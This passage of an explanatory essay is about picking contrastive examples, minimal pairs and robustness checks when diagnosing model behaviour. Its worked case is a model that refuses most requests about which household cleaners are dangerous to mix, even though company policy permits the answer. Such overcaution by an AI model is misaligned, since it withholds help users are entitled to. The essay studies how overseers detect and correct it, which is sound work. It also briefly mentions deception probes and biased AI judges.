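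Most edits took one to three minutes each, or 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Edits to a test of sentence structure took about 15 minutes each.

For the question about cleaners, the developer writes down three possible replies: the full answer, a partial answer that admits it is incomplete, and a reply based on inspecting the labels in the user's cupboard. In the list of prompts, the developer replaces "dangerous" with "safe" or a nonsense word, and the cleaners with laundry colors, medicines, paints or pool chemicals.

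### Choosing among thousands of pairs

A developer who collects preferences may have thousands of candidate pairs and enough money to label a few hundred. The statistical theory of optimal design offers rules for choosing them. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply one to reward models. They describe each response by a list of numbers, its features, and treat the reward as a weighted sum of them. The information in a set of labeled pairs is then

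*I* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) *d*ᵢ*d*ᵢᵀ

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the features of the two responses in pair *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the current estimate of the chance that the first response wins. The rule, called D-optimality, picks the set of pairs for which the determinant of *I* is largest. Two nearly identical responses contribute little because *d* is small. An obvious choice also contributes little, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero. Shen and colleagues compare it to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner.

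With two features and two pairs, the determinant is

*v*₁*v*₂(*a*₁*b*₂ − *a*₂*b*₁)²

where *v* is *p*(1 − *p*) for each pair, and *a* and *b* are the differences in the two features. Suppose the features are information and courtesy, and the current reward model gives 2 points per unit of information and 1 per unit of courtesy. The table shows three pairs of replies to the question about cleaners.

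| Pair | Difference in information, courtesy | Difference in reward | *p* | *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal and curt refusal | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 |
| Partial answer and polite refusal | 1, 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 |
| Full answer and curt refusal | 2, 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |

If the developer can collect two labels, labeling the first two pairs gives 0.197 × 0.105 × 1 = 0.021. Replacing the second pair with the third gives 0.197 × 0.0066 × 4 = 0.0052, a quarter as much, because almost everyone would prefer the full answer to the curt refusal. Labeling the first pair twice gives 0, since neither label would reveal anything about the value of information.

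*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bases its selection rule on the idea that near-ties are the most informative pairs. A rule based on that idea alone would select the two refusals both times.

The D-optimal rule needs a current reward model to estimate *p*. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) leave out the factor that depends on *p*, so they can fix the whole plan before anyone gives feedback. In a simplified version of their example, 999 pairs differ only in courtesy and one differs only in information. A hundred labels assigned at random would miss that one pair about 90% of the time, whereas the optimal plan gives it half of the labels. They also prove that, with *d* features, some optimal plan needs at most *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different questions, which is 3 for two features and 55 for ten.

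Evidence on how much these rules help in practice is mixed. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on three language models and two datasets, using existing reward models in place of human graders. The D-optimal rule and a variant that accounts for earlier labels gave the most efficient and stable learning. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over random pairs when language models were trained directly with DPO, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

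These results don't directly conflict. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, which picks prompts where the model is uncertain and then the pairs with the largest gap in reward. This is nearly the opposite of looking for near-ties. Their rule helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Under one judge, its average score on general benchmarks fell by about 10 points with random pairs but stayed level with selected ones. Random selection seems a sensible default for DPO, at least for models of the size they tested (up to 7 billion parameters). The D-optimal rule is more attractive when labels are expensive and the developer is training a reward model.

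### Changing one property at a time

Small edits are useful because they leave fewer explanations for a change in behavior. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows how much they can reduce the number of questions an overseer needs to ask in an ideal case. Suppose a model refuses every request whose hazard, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds an unknown threshold. An overseer who keeps halving the range can locate the threshold to within 0.01 in seven questions. If the answer comes with the closest request that the model treats the opposite way, one question is enough, because that request lies at the threshold.

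The overseer must know that this is the closest such request. If they know only that it is within a certain distance, the advantage for thresholds mostly disappears.

The closest alternative can also be useless. Suppose a model refuses only prompts that contain all of certain trigger words, and the overseer has a list of 20 suspects. Finding the triggers by testing individual prompts can take 20 attempts. But if the overseer starts from a prompt with none of the words, the closest refused prompt contains exactly the triggers, so one attempt is enough. Suppose another phrase turns every refusal into an answer and every answer into a refusal. Adding or removing that phrase is then always among the smallest edits that change the decision, so the closest alternatives may reveal nothing about the triggers, and the overseer can need 20 attempts again.

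The question about cleaners contains both the alarming word and the chemical topic. To separate their effects, the developer writes questions with both, only one, or neither. Researchers use the same method to separate a model's internal representations of harm and refusal. The table shows how many of the 30 replies to each question were refusals.

| Topic | "Dangerous to mix" | "Safe to mix" |
|---|---|---|
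| Household cleaners | 24 | 22 |
| Laundry colors | 1 | 0 |

The refusals depend on the topic and hardly at all on the word "dangerous." When testing every combination, though, each extra property doubles the number of prompts. Five properties would require 32 prompts, or 960 replies at 30 replies per prompt.

### Keeping the alternatives realistic

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) proposes that, when looking for a cause, we consider only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. Suppose someone's flowers die in hot weather because nobody watered them. If a neighbor had promised to water them, watering was at least as normal as not watering, so the neighbor's failure counts as a cause. The same failure by a neighbor who had made no promise doesn't count, because watering would have been less normal than not watering.

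"Normal" can mean common or in line with a rule, and rules affect people's judgments about causes. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment about a professor and an administrative assistant who each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving no pens. The department allows only assistants to take pens. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants' average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 2.2, compared with −1.2 for the assistant.

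The two meanings of "normal" can conflict for a refusal. The model gave a full answer in 6 of its 30 replies to the original question, so it is able to answer, but it refused four times as often. If company policy permits the answer, answering is more normal in the sense of following the rules. The developer is deciding whether to bring the model into line with the policy, so the policy seems the better guide here, and the full answer stays on the list. The reply based on the user's labels comes off the list because this model can't see the cupboard. The nonsense word would isolate the effect of "dangerous" well, but it also comes off because no user writes that way and the model might respond to the oddness.

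Critics of minimal pairs often object that the edited texts are unnatural. One reply is to look for pairs that already exist. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether language models rank highly on multiple-choice tests by guessing from the options alone. They searched for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was a wrong option in the other, then used those two answers as the only options for both questions. For example, "rain" and "the sun" are the options for a question about what increases moisture and for another about what some aerosols block. A model that ignores the question can do no better than chance on such pairs.

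The search produced 820 questions, and three annotators found the wrong options more plausible than those from random pairings. Twelve models ranked almost the same on these questions as on the full test (Kendall's τ was about 0.9), so the leaders probably weren't ahead because they guessed from the options. Using existing questions limits coverage, since only about 11% of the original 7,611 made it into the set. A developer could search real conversations in much the same way for questions about mixing things, but would probably find few exact matches.

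### Measuring how far the conclusion moves

When several reasonable alternatives remain, picking one would be arbitrary. Statisticians face the same problem when they can analyze one dataset in many defensible ways. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose running every analysis that fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another, then plotting the results in order of size.

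"Specification Curve Analysis" re-examines a published claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five choices, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure femininity, produced 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Only 37 analyses, about 2%, supported the claim with a statistically significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. A plot of the estimates also shows which choices change them. To test the results as a whole, the researchers shuffle the names among the hurricanes, repeat all the analyses many times, and check how often the shuffled data support the claim as strongly as the real data.

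An AI judge's instructions create similar choices. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model assess the same responses under 12 versions of its instructions. The measured rate of harmful responses shifted by up to 24.2 percentage points. Even superficial rewording that kept the same general approach shifted it by up to 20.1 points. An overseer who compared two approaches using one wording of each could therefore easily mistake an effect of wording for a real difference between the approaches.

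Running the same comparison twice shows how much movement to expect from chance. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 judge two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions, and repeated each setup unchanged. Repeating the standard setup moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9%. Since that setup also disagreed with its own repeat on 19.3% of prompts, the effect of the new instructions was roughly

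26.9 − (21.2 + 19.3)/2 = 6.7 points

Another setup, which asked for a verdict without reasoning, had an effect of 28.2 points by the same calculation. But it also dropped instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole effect. Yorke recommends choosing a few alternative setups in advance and reporting how much each changes the overall score and individual verdicts, along with the same figures for an unchanged repeat. This is much more practical than running 1,728 analyses, although the eight setups and their repeats still took 17,000 calls to the judge.

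The developer now asks the question about cleaners again and tries the other topics.

| "Which … are dangerous to mix?" | Refusals out of 30 | Gap from first run |
|---|---|---|
| Household cleaners, first run | 24 | |
| Household cleaners, repeated | 22 | 7 points |
| Laundry colors | 1 | 77 points |
| Medicines | 5 | 63 points |
| Paints | 15 | 30 points |
| Pool chemicals | 23 | 3 points |

A developer who had tried only questions about laundry would have blamed the mention of cleaners. The result for pool chemicals suggests that the model reacts to household chemicals more generally. The model usually answers questions about medicines, which can also be dangerous to combine, so danger alone is probably not the trigger.

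The choice of reply needs the same treatment. If reviewers prefer both the full answer and the openly partial one to the refusal, the case for retraining doesn't depend on which of the two the company would accept.

### Confirming on new cases

Picking the most striking alternative after seeing the results exaggerates the effect. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of refusing any question on each of ten topics, and an overseer collects 30 replies per topic. By chance, the lowest refusal rate among the ten will average just under 10%. An overseer who reports only that topic will overstate the contrast with cleaners by about 10 percentage points.

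The remedy is to choose the alternatives on one set of cases and measure the effect on another. Yorke does this on a small scale when testing whether verdicts change more often on close calls, measuring closeness in one run and counting the changes in others. Du and colleagues check their selected comparisons against held-out human preferences. Natarajan and colleagues' results with probes matched to particular kinds of deception show why this matters, since the gains were largest when the researchers picked the best probe after seeing the results.

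Confirmation costs extra data, and the new cases must be different enough to be a real test. More replies to the question about laundry would only make the laundry figure more precise. The developer instead writes 20 new questions about combining household chemicals, such as drain openers and descalers, and 20 about combining other things. The developer's report could then read:

> When asked which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, the model refused in 80% of replies, and in 73% when asked again. Asking which are "safe" to mix made no clear difference. The gap between this refusal rate and the rate for other topics ranged from 3 points (pool chemicals) to 77 points (laundry colors). On new questions, the model refused 14 of 20 about household chemicals and 1 of 20 about other topics. Reviewers preferred a full answer to the refusal, and they also preferred a partial answer that said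 it was partial. The comparison excluded three alternatives: a curt refusal, because it had no bearing on the decision; a reply that required seeing the user's cupboard; and a prompt containing a nonsense word. New training examples should cover household chemicals in general, and tests after retraining should check that the model still refuses clearly harmful requests.

### Objections and remaining judgments

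The most serious objection is that the list may omit the alternative that matters. The developer never changed the system prompt. If the prompt contains a rule against advice about chemicals, every result above could have come out the same, and retraining would be the wrong remedy. Halpern and Hitchcock make the general point that a causal model can't represent an unattended campfire as the cause of a forest fire if it has no variable for unattended campfires. Gardner and colleagues warn that even experts won't think of every gap, so a contrast set can show that a model fails but can't confirm that it has the intended ability.

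Publishing the list at least lets someone else notice the omission. Asking people with different jobs to add to it should also help, since whoever wrote the system prompt would probably have thought of the rule. The developer can still add alternatives after seeing results, as long as the report labels them as late additions and new cases confirm them.

Automated search can produce a longer list, but it misses the alternatives that the searching model tends to overlook. It can also make a known bias worse. Suppose an AI judge favors longer replies by 10 points too much on chemistry questions and 10 points too little on cooking questions. The errors cancel in an even mix. But if a selection rule scores chemistry questions as more informative and picks nine of them for every cooking question, the judge favors longer replies by 8 points too much on average.

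Du and colleagues address this by estimating the judge's bias together with the human preferences and choosing pairs that help tell them apart. On Chatbot Arena data with 17 judges, this reduced the average loss from acting on an imperfect reward by 29.1% compared with a similar rule that ignored the bias when choosing pairs. But they show that a poor description of the bias can cancel or reverse the benefit. An overseer should therefore keep some human labels that the search never uses, and take some candidates from people or a different model.

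Minimal pairs can also be too similar to train on. The D-optimal rule selected the polite and curt refusals. That pair is reasonable for training a reward model, but using it in DPO could make both refusals less likely. A developer can use close pairs to explain and test behavior, then train on refusals paired with full answers, perhaps after screening those pairs with a similarity score such as CHES.

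The procedure leaves some choices to judgment, including which decision is worth informing and whether common practice or company policy should define a normal reply. Simonsohn and colleagues accept that competent researchers will disagree about which analyses are reasonable, and say their method will help such debates without ending them. Halpern and Hitchcock think people can defend and criticize a choice of norms on rational grounds, as a lawyer must when arguing that a defendant caused some harm. Overseers also have to decide how much change in a gap is too much. A gap that shrinks from 77 points to 3 clearly changes what the developer should do, but if pool chemicals had produced a gap of 40 points, two developers could reasonably have chosen different training examples.
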